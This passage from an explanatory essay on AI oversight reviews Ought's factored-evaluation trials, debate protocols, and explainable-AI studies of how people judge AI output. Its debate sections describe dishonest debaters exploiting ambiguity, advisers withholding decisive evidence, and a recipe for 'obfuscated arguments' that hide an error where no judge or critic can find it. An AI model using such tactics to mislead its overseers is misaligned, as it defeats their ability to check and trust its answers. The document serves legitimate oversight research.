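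Across the 49 trees, the same three settings gave these results at depth 2. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Ought published.

| Setting | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile above 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile above 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median above 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 60% | 25% | 55% |

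Ought found that few combinations of settings gave both high precision and high accuracy. The ones that did well in this experiment rely on the most sceptical judge. At the fitted setting for depth 2, one person who rates one step much below 23% can get a whole tree rejected, however confident everyone else is. This setting caught nearly every false claim but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. If the judgments were independent, a rejection rate this high would need only about 3% of the judgments on true claims to fall below the cut-off. Each tree has some 32 judgments, so even rare low ratings can lead to many true claims being rejected, much as false rejections grow with the number of checks in Zhang and colleagues' protocol.

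The number of judges therefore also affects the verdict. The lowest of twelve judgments tends to be lower than the lowest of four, so a step that more people judged was more likely to fail. Ought did not control the number of judgments per step and lists this among the experiment's flaws.

### How much judges of the same step disagreed

Ought had expected pooling people's judgments to correct occasional mistakes, but their estimates for the same step varied widely, and they tended to believe the claims. The average judgment was above 50% for most steps, including those whose claims the experts had written as false, so using the average as the verdict would have let more false claims through.

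Some true claims got high ratings from nearly everyone, but no false claim was rated low by nearly everyone, even though the experts who wrote the false claims thought them plainly false. The flaw in a false claim is clear to someone who has read the review but hard to see from a few quotes picked to support the claim.

Strong doubt about a step was still evidence that the root claim was false. Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its judgments and looked at the weakest step in each tree. That step scored below 25% in nine trees with false root claims and in only one with a true root claim. But the other 16 trees with false root claims had no step that weak.

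Ought suspects that its instructions weren't clear enough, which may explain part of the disagreement. It suggests starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Until someone does that, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judges and how much from the difficulty of working out what a film critic meant.

### Why judges accepted false claims

Ought studied the mistakes made at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims accepted at this setting, one more than its published percentages imply, and looked for the causes in each tree.

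In eight of the nine trees, judges had overlooked missing evidence for part of the claim. Eight trees had single steps that were too complex, and seven had both problems. Ought also found ambiguous or figurative evidence in three trees, root claims that were not definitely false in three, and badly chosen rebuttals in two.

The tree about the banned film shows how judges can overlook missing evidence. A judge of the root claim reads four subclaims: the reviewer stresses the film's politics, stresses its criticism of Communism, describes a politically charged reception and is excited that the film is spreading. None of them specifies what the excitement was about. A judge can miss this because the four together seem to imply that the reviewer is excited about the spread of the film's politics. Ought told the judge to assume that all four are true, but that doesn't supply the missing evidence.

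The rebuttal couldn't fix this either. The person who chose the rebuttals had read the review but could only quote from it, and a critic has no reason to write that the politics weren't what excited him. A rebutter allowed to write their own claims could have said "the reviewer is praising the art here". Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotes, but had not tried it.

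A claim about another film, that it features a group of high-school activists, went wrong at the level of the quotes. Its evidence was that the "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that it "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes cases like this with two probabilities, where *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text of the review:

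P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The quote alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. A rebuttal could hold only 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

### Why judges rejected true claims

At the same setting, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Eight of these rejections were partly due to mistakes by the people who built the trees, such as writing subclaims that were more specific than necessary. Better quality control might prevent such mistakes.

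Indirect evidence, which was a problem in six trees, is harder to fix. One review describes a woman called Ruth who puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in front of her in traffic, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, though no single sentence does. A few short quotes can't convey that, and Ought expected larger trees to do better. But under the weakest-link rule, each added step is another place where a tree can fail.

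These errors come from arguments made for the experiment. Each claim and its tree were written by the same person, and Ought had told its experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best. An AI system's answer to a question someone needs answered may split into steps much less neatly. Some judges also worked on several steps of the same tree, so they could have picked up context they weren't supposed to have, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who reported it.

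### Recognising a bad step and finding it

Ought collected judgments on every step, so its judges never had to choose which ones to check. The experiment therefore measures how well people judge steps they are given. The spot-checking that Ought hoped to reach eventually would also require choosing the steps.

The result still limits how much a judge could gain by choosing well which parts of a tree to open. At the setting that Ought used to study mistakes, the pooled judges rejected about two thirds of the false claims. They also rejected half of the true ones, so they probably rejected some of the false ones by luck. The judge who found the error in the 32-leaf tree 59% of the time always recognised it when she read it. If she recognised it only two thirds of the time, her success rate would fall to 39%. A single reader might do even worse, because many of Ought's judges leaned towards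 believing false claims.

On the other hand, hiding the rest of the tree may have made the judges less accurate. The person judging the root claim about the banned film could not see the quotes beneath subclaim 4, which might have shown what the reviewer was excited about. A navigable display would have let her open that branch, but she would first have had to wonder what the excitement was about, and that doubt alone might have led her to mark the step down.

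### Earlier tools for opening hidden text

Ought had built tools in which people did choose what to open. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes how such a tool could let someone who has only 15 minutes contribute to a task as large as summarising a book. She works in a *workspace*, a small page that shows her question and little else. The book appears as a *pointer*, a label that stands for hidden text. When she opens the pointer, she sees the first few sentences and another pointer to the rest. She can also pass a pointer to someone else without opening it.

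Each workspace has a budget, and when the worker asks a subquestion, she decides how much of the budget its answer may use. She therefore chooses both what to read and how much effort each branch deserves. But the people in these workspaces were producing answers, not checking an AI's. In a talk in May 2018, Ought presented a version with a typed command, "view", for opening a pointer, and announced that it had just released Patchwork, a command-line program for answering questions by splitting them into subquestions. Its web app Mosaic let people build trees of questions and answers with pointers. As of July, Ought (2018) had tried these ideas only in informal sessions with one user at a time.

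By December, Ought (2018) had given Mosaic time budgets and limits on how many characters could enter or leave a workspace. It had also run seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Most sessions gave participants about 90 seconds per workspace, and Ought thought the rush might be making the problem harder than necessary. It came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters per workspace.

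In its first internal trials, Ought asked people to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers. It later dropped the request and let them do whatever the software allowed. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group splitting the work at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought called this work exploratory and did not report how well people chose what to open.

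### When judges asked the questions

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version closer to judging an AI's answers on a limited budget. A judge had to decide, for example, what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and nobody could lie about what was in the text or where a quote appeared in it.

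Each question a judge asked went to a new judge, who saw only that question and the two experts' answers to it. The new judge had to pick the honest answer and could ask further questions. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* illustrates this with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. A judge who has never heard of the plan must decide whether it could have worked. She might ask for the best argument that one answer is better than the other, and then ask how strong that argument is. A second judge considers the question about its strength, and so on until a judge can decide without asking anything more.

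The judges did not choose well enough for this to work, and Ought wrote that it had not yet shown the method to be reliable. It had hoped that people would discover good ways of questioning as they played, but the tactics that emerged mostly suited this particular game. Ought's own staff also struggled to devise good strategies, and a background in probability and logic seemed to help. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought then tried having the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest to each other, which took part of the choice away from the judges.

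This is weak evidence against letting judges choose their own checks. Ought gave no figures for how often the judges were right. Its judges also had to invent their questions and deal with an expert who was trying to fool them, whereas a judge with a navigable display picks from branches on the screen.

One strategy from this period was to ask each expert for a complete argument in a standard format at the start, and then check the arguments. William Saunders, who suggested a form of this strategy, was also a researcher on the 2020 experiment, which gave judges finished trees and did not require them to ask questions.

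Ought stopped its factored-evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a forecasting tool that became an AI research assistant. Ought never tested the larger trees it had hoped for, with five levels and claims about whole collections of books. When Evans posted the results on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai commented that they "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about.

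## Debate: an opponent chooses which branch the judge sees

Ought's judges struggled partly because they had to decide what to ask next. In a debate between two AI systems, an opponent makes that choice for the judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, the systems can answer without debating.

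### One path to one small question

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the objections that each side picked as the most damaging, and nothing about beaches or temperatures, which a full comparison would cover. If the best available objection fails, weaker ones should fail too, so one line of argument can stand in for the whole tree. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

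Barnes, Christiano and colleagues work through a small case in *Writeup*, their account of research on debate at OpenAI in 2019. One debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debater has to split the nine by range, for instance into five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The opponent disputes the five. The debater splits those into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and the opponent disputes the two. The judge then has to check only the five numbers from 6 to 10, of which only 7 is prime. In Irving and colleagues' version, the halving continues until one number remains, so a count up to a million would take about 20 rounds.

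The same applies to the 32-leaf tree from the earlier calculation, which has one wrong leaf below five levels of two-way branches. A critic who knows where the error is names the faulty branch at each level. The judge reads ten nodes if she looks at both branches every time, or five if she reads only the ones the critic names. She finds the error if she recognises it when she reads it. Doubling the number of leaves adds one more level.

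Going down the tree level by level matters when the tree is too large to write out, because the system defending the answer has to produce only the branches that the critic disputes. If the whole tree were already written out, the critic could point directly to the disputed leaf.

A critic can also expose omissions, which none of the three displays can do. In the grant example, the critic could accept all four subquestions but object that the rules also require a safeguarding policy. The OpenAI team later added a question to every round asking whether the subanswers support the answer above them, so that a debater could dispute how the question was broken down.

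Even if the answer is right, the critic has to attack some part of the reasoning. The judge rules on only one leaf, so she has fewer chances to reject a right answer by mistake than if she checked all 32. But the critic can pick the leaf she is most likely to misjudge.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale, with programs as both judge and debaters. The judge had been trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time if the debater arguing for the wrong digit had to commit to it in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. The 74.4% figure is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the commitment left the judge only two digits to choose between.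 The debaters could also try out moves on the judge before making them, which is impossible with a human judge.

Irving and colleagues point out that a debate follows one line of evidence while many judgements combine several, so debate may suit some questions badly. They proposed that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they were unsure whether this works when combining the evidence is more complicated than adding it up.

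### Human debates about physics

In 2019, the OpenAI team had people debate, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

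At first, the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the debates did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. The team then made the debates follow a tree. Each side supported its position with a few short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue because that was the most demanding test.

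Dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguity in short claims. In a question about a melting iceberg, for example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it, so a debater could use one meaning to defend the first step of an argument and the other to defend the second. The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know which branch the debate later followed. AI systems can be copied this way. With human debaters, the team either had a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answer the question, or replayed the debate from the earlier round.

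### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Cross-examination did not solve the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a fatal error. Both debaters know there is an error because the conclusion is false, but neither knows where it is.

Their example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians know that it is a product of smaller primes, but its factors are not public. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and claims both that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Each claim splits into claims about narrower ranges,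 and nearly every path ends at a true statement. Anyone who could reliably identify a false claim at every level could find the factors.

The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is flawed but can't show where. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring the number is much harder than checking the proof. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

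They also give a recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, and then argues for two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one step is false. It is step 2 if A is true and step 1 if A is false. The debater can split each step again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After five rounds there are 32 leaves, and each is equally likely to be the one false leaf. A critic who is certain that F is false would then have a 1 in 32 chance of naming the right path, no better than a judge who guesses at every level.

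Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they studied. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, not a count of debates won and lost. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments.

Judges can't distrust arguments just because they're long, since honest ones can be long too. Two honest trees already had around 30 nodes each when the team had expanded them less than halfway. In their leaves, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. An expert may know an answer through experience or concepts that a layperson lacks, and replacing these with steps that a layperson can follow makes the argument much longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that an AI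 system may be able to check a short version of its reasoning even when the version that people could judge is too long for the system to write out.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would have found a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either fairly short or stays correct unless it has many flaws, like the robust computations that Chen and colleagues later studied. For other arguments, the critic may lose its main advantage over random search.

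### Judges who saw only quoted passages

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate where checking a step was easy. The questions were about science fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but could not read the story. In each round, two debaters who had read it could each write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software marked genuine quotes, so debaters could not invent quotations. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

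The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser defended one of the two answers, chosen at random. The adviser could write and quote as much per round as two debaters together. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both judges and debaters. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

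| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 |
| GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 |

After the human debates, judges scored about 8.5 points below the best score the researchers thought possible, given that some questions were flawed. The 10-point gap between human debate and consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). But the comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into data collection and the group of debaters changed over time.

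Judges learned more from less text when two opponents chose the passages than in a consultancy, where one adviser chose them. On average, they saw 3.5% of the story in a human debate and 5.8% in a human consultancy. Advisers who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. They could quote only real passages, but they could leave out the ones that settled the question. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Careful questioning sometimes drew it out, but the judge had to guess what was missing, whereas in a debate the opponent had a strong incentive to quote it.

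In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. These percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each format.

GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. It also quoted little and often repeated itself. But this was a 2023 model, and a system that argued more skilfully for wrong answers could mislead judges as much as the human advisers did, or more.

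Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, possibly because a few passages could usually settle the answer and both debaters could read the whole story.

### Later studies with human judges

The experiments on stories used judges who knew nothing about the subject, but later studies looked at people who already held an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. The judges were right about 70% of the time after a debate between AI systems and 60% after consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who started and finished with a wrong answer, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

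Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and, in consultancy, the adviser. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate or consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed about the same with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

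Debate produced a real but modest gain. Judges started out less accurate than a coin toss and ended only a little more accurate. The researchers chose topics that few people know well and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The judges could not inspect a hidden text or certified quotes, so they had to rely on the arguments. When the researchers asked a different group about a related claim that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. A debate that follows one path may therefore teach a judge little about neighbouring branches.

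Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that access to evidence explains much of the disagreement between studies. Debate has tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without such a text, it has not consistently beaten letting judges answer directly, though much of that evidence comes from AI judges. Debate did not help people significantly in the earliest experiments on the same kind of story questions, which had one or two turns and let judges skim the story for 90 seconds.

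Consultancy may also be too easy for debate to beat. Its adviser defends a wrong answer half the time, much more often than a good AI system would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says consultancy could cause automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. It reports that judges in a 2024 experiment agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and so became less accurate. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds when an adviser may be lying, but not that debate beats a navigable display of the same evidence.

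### Letting the defender choose

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with hidden errors by changing what each side has to find. One system, the *prover*, defends an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, tests it.

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
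3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The next round is about that subclaim, and so on until the question is small enough for a person to answer.

The defender now chooses the branch, and the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

The two-step argument for the false claim F shows why this helps. An estimator with no idea whether A is true can give each step a 50% probability. The argument is sound only if both steps hold, so it is at most 50% likely to be sound. To defend it, the prover must show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction, but it doesn't know whether A is true either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover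 does.

The protocol has two proven guarantees. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover wins against any estimator, but only if it can break the problem into subclaims that it can solve and that form a *stable* argument. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion.

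Long chains of reasoning can easily fail this condition. If an argument needs 32 steps to be true, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 97% could reduce the chance that all are true to as low as 4%. The estimator can therefore defeat even a correct argument of this type by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. In their example of an AI system that writes code, the prover could make its case more stable by supplying enough tests that no single one has to be conclusive.

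A July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of the earlier preprint, which defined stability using the wrong probabilities. Like Chen and colleagues' protocols, this protocol does not allow for a judge who misreads a question. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoided obfuscation without the stability condition, but its debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge.

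### The judge, the critic or chance

In the 32-leaf tree, the judge can read ten nodes no matter who chooses the branches, but her chance of reaching the leaf with the error depends on what the chooser knows.

| Who chooses | What the chooser knows | Chance of reaching the wrong leaf |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Which of two branches looks worse, correctly seven times in ten | 17% |
| The judge | The same, correctly nine times in ten | 59% |
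| A critic | Where the error is | 100% |
| A critic | Only that the answer is wrong | 3% |
| Chance, drawing ten leaves | Nothing | 31% |

A judge who chooses which branch to open needs a sense of where errors tend to occur. If a critic chooses, she needs to know less about the subject but something about the critic. The critic's failure to find a fault supports the answer only if the critic could have found one and had a reason to report it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player says that a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't reveal it, the judge can accept the claim, because the second player can see the photograph and would win by exposing a lie. In an obfuscated argument, the critic may be unable to locate the error, so its failure to name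 one is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

Choosing which steps to check at random works without any knowledge of the error or an honest opponent. It requires a complete list of steps that the AI can't change after the draw, and either the list must be short or the argument must be one that fails only when many steps are wrong. Debate doesn't require a complete list, so it appeals to people who expect arguments too long to write out.

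If the list exists, a judge could use the mixed checks that Zhang and colleagues propose, replacing her own suspicions with the critic's suggestions. The guarantee would then hold even if the critic was incompetent or working with the system it was supposed to criticise.

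## Explanations on demand in explainable-AI research

A judge with no critic has to decide on her own whether an answer needs a closer look. Researchers in explainable AI have studied people in this position for years, usually with simpler material than a reasoning tree. A program predicts something, such as the mood of a paragraph or the illness behind a set of symptoms, and the user can look at an explanation of the prediction. Often the explanation only lists the factors that raised or lowered the prediction. Such a list can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong, so a reader may find no faulty step in it.

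Many of these studies asked whether people liked the program, trusted it or felt they understood it. Fewer gave them wrong predictions and counted how many people accepted. How much people like a program often doesn't match how accurately they judge its predictions, and only the count of accepted mistakes directly shows whether an explanation helps them judge.

### A mood meter that hid its mistakes

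In 2018, Springer and Whittaker tested the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. It gave a weight to each of 600 words and updated the rating as the person typed. Its ratings were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only a meter that filled up and turned greener for positive writing. The other also coloured each word to show how it had affected the rating.

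Seventy-four people wrote about a recent emotional experience with each of two versions, a plain meter and one with coloured words. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred it and 37 preferred the plain meter, and they trusted the two about equally. Both versions ran on the same model, so neither was more accurate.

Thirteen people said the colours distracted them, although scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. The colours also exposed the program's mistakes, which is a reason for preferring the plain meter that matters more to a judge. One participant thought "isolated" was the most negative thing they had written, saw that the program had marked it as unimportant, and "couldn't get past that". The plain meter made the same mistakes without showing them. Nearly a quarter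 of the people who preferred it said it took the whole text into account, when it only added up words.

Springer and Whittaker took this as a reason to start with simple feedback, because hiding small errors lets users form a rough idea of how a program works. That may suit someone keeping a mood diary, but someone whose job is to catch errors has reason to be wary of overviews, since the plain meter looked more capable than it was because it left out the evidence against it.

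Showing the details also caused false alarms. In a second study with 12 students, some objected that the program had coloured the word "I" as slightly negative, although earlier research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four students thought the overall rating clashed with the colours, for instance because most coloured words were green but the rating was low. They had assumed the program counted good and bad words, but one strongly negative word could cancel several mildly positive ones. Similarly, a judge who opens a branch with the wrong idea of how it should look may reject a sound answer.

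The students usually settled for a simple theory of how the program worked and looked harder only when something contradicted it. Similarly, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure. If people open details mainly when something surprises them, they probably won't examine an error that fits their expectations.

Half of the students in this second study saw the colours only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". One of them then tried to click the button again and was disappointed that nothing more appeared. This gave Springer and Whittaker the idea for *progressive disclosure* of explanations, in which each click reveals another layer. The first click would show a sentence about the method, the next the few words that mattered most, and later ones the remaining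 words and how the researchers had collected the data. Designers of early word processors had used the general technique long before to hide advanced controls from beginners.

### Layered explanations from 2024 to 2026

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. Their explanations described the data behind an AI system, including how its developers had collected the data and what it was meant for. The explanations were either summaries or detailed, and each came in a version that showed everything at once and one that revealed the text on demand. This design resembles the three displays in the grant example, although the text described data and did not argue for an answer.

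Participants preferred the detailed explanations and reported more trust and better understanding with them, though these took more effort to read. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that effort. It made people feel they had learned more, but did little to increase their trust or their sense of understanding the system. There may have been little overload to relieve, since participants rated the effort of the detailed explanations at only 3.5 out of 7 on average.

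We don't know what these participants would have done with a wrong answer, because they made no decisions that mattered. Anik and Bunt asked them to name each system's strengths and weaknesses and scored their accuracy. In a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), they call this a limited test of understanding, partly because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same text. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, possibly favouring the parts that matched their first impressions. These readers could come away feeling better informed than they were. The summaries, by contrast, sometimes left people doubtful, which is arguably better for a judge who can still check further.

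An earlier experiment by Anik and Bunt (2024) comes closer to testing what happens when people choose where to look. Thirty-nine people received the same information about the data behind an automated hiring system. Some read it as a continuous story, while others had to pick questions to see the answers. They then wrote critiques of the system. Anik's summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), reports that the people who picked questions felt more in control and wrote more precise critiques. But they investigated only what they already suspected and missed problems they had not thought to ask about. The people who read the story made more connections between the issues.

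The grants officer would have the same weakness if she never thought to ask about equipment. The evidence is thin, though. Anik's summary gives no figures for the missed problems, and the published abstract reports only that the format affected what people emphasised and how accurate their critiques were. He suggests beginning with a short narrative and letting people open the details from there, which would give them at least some idea of what to ask about.

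### Doctors and a layered medical assistant

Springer and Whittaker had suggested layers for medicine too, starting with a patient's risk score and ending with a tool for changing the patient's details to see how the score changes. Zhou and colleagues, who tested interactive displays of maths solutions, cite a 2025 journal article as showing that layered explanations reduce overload and support appropriate reliance in clinical settings. The article's first author, Deepa Muralidhar, also wrote a dissertation on what appears to be the same research, and it supports a more modest conclusion.

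Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, built a mock-up of Docus.ai, an AI system that suggests diagnoses from a person's symptoms. The mock-up spread follow-up questions, possible diagnoses and recommended tests over several screens. Users could also click on a highlighted symptom to see a diagram linking it to an illness. Muralidhar interviewed eight doctors and nurses and eight medical students, and surveyed about 50 other people.

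Most of the doctors and students liked receiving the information in pieces. One doctor said that separate graphs and suggestions made it easier to weigh everything and decide for oneself. But at least four of the medical professionals thought that the system showed patients too much, and one predicted that it would make them more anxious. The students did not share this worry, but some of the survey respondents did, and one said that clicking through screens to reach the full answer would add to a patient's stress. The doctors also objected to seeing a long list of tests early on, so Muralidhar moved the tests to the end.

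The study collected opinions about a mock-up, and Muralidhar states that it covers only users' perspectives. It did not require anyone to catch a wrong diagnosis. Survey respondents watched a recording of the mock-up, so they did not choose what to open. Springer and Whittaker had found that people's expectations of an explanation changed once they used the program, which is a reason to be careful with ratings based on a video.

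The interviews did turn up one real error. Two doctors pointed out that each diagram tied a single symptom to a single illness. Muralidhar redrew the diagrams with several symptoms, but they were still inaccurate, and at least one doctor disapproved. The medical students found the redrawn diagrams very helpful, and one was a self-described "big fan". The people with the least medical experience welcomed an explanation that more experienced readers could see was wrong, and the diagrams would have looked successful in a survey about helpfulness alone.

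### When more detail did not catch more mistakes

Some earlier experiments did measure people's decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) examined why a person working with an AI often does no better than the AI alone. The researchers included cases unlike the ones the AI had learned from. An AI tends to make more mistakes on these, so a person has more chance to help.

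In randomised experiments on three tasks, the researchers also let some participants interact with the explanations. These participants found the AI more useful, but their decisions improved only a little. The researchers thought that interaction might reinforce people's existing biases. That would fit Anik and Bunt's study, where participants used their freedom to ask about what they already suspected. People who choose their own questions can easily choose ones that lead to the answer they expect.

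Showing all of a model's workings has its own problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared models that used few or many inputs, with their workings either shown or hidden. It measured how well people could predict a model's output, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its mistakes. People were best at predicting the output of a model that used few inputs and showed its workings. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting for its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, with so much on the screen that people paid less attention to whether the answer was sensible.

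A display can therefore help people understand how a model reached an answer while making them less likely to notice that the answer is wrong. The overheads leaf in the grant application could have this effect, because its division is correct and only the base is wrong. The experiment is evidence against displaying everything at once, but it provides little evidence about letting people choose, because no group could open the details when they wanted them.

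### Making people ask, wait or decide first

A navigable display usually shows the AI's answer first and the reasons only when the reader opens them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) instead tested holding back the answer, using *cognitive forcing functions*, features that push people to think before they go along with a recommendation. One design made people ask for the AI's advice, another made them wait for it, and a third made them decide for themselves before they saw it.

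These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people an explanation with the recommendation. But there was a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chose its interface by user preference could therefore end up with the one that let the most errors through.

The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, more than others. Springer and Whittaker had guessed in 2018 that this trait might help explain why their users disagreed about the coloured words. If the pattern holds for reasoning trees, a more demanding interface would be less helpful to the judges most likely to accept an answer without checking it than to those who already like to think things through.

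For the grant application, a forcing design might hide the "yes" beside costs until the officer had said whether she expected the overheads to comply. To answer, she would have to recall or look up the 15% rule, a step she skips when she has already seen the system's "yes". With forty applications to review, she might also learn to type "yes" without looking. The researchers call for more work on the right amount and timing of forcing, and a single experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through months of daily use.

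### When opening an explanation is worth the effort

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh whether an AI's explanation is worth checking. Earlier researchers often attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust, as if people were bound to follow an AI that sounded right. In the last of their five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated how much different explanations were worth to the people who used them. They adapted a method from psychology that puts a monetary value on effort by offering people a choice between an easier task for less pay and a harder one for more.

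For example, suppose the grants officer would spend up to ten minutes guarding against a mistake in a budget, given how rarely the AI gets one wrong. The times below are invented.

| What she finds when she opens costs | Time to check | Can the check expose the wrong base? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the word "yes" | 25 minutes to rebuild the budget herself | Yes | She accepts it unchecked |
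| "£14,000 is 14% of £100,000" | 1 minute | No | She checks the division and accepts it |
| The rule on equipment, next to the equipment cost | 3 minutes | Yes | She finds the error |

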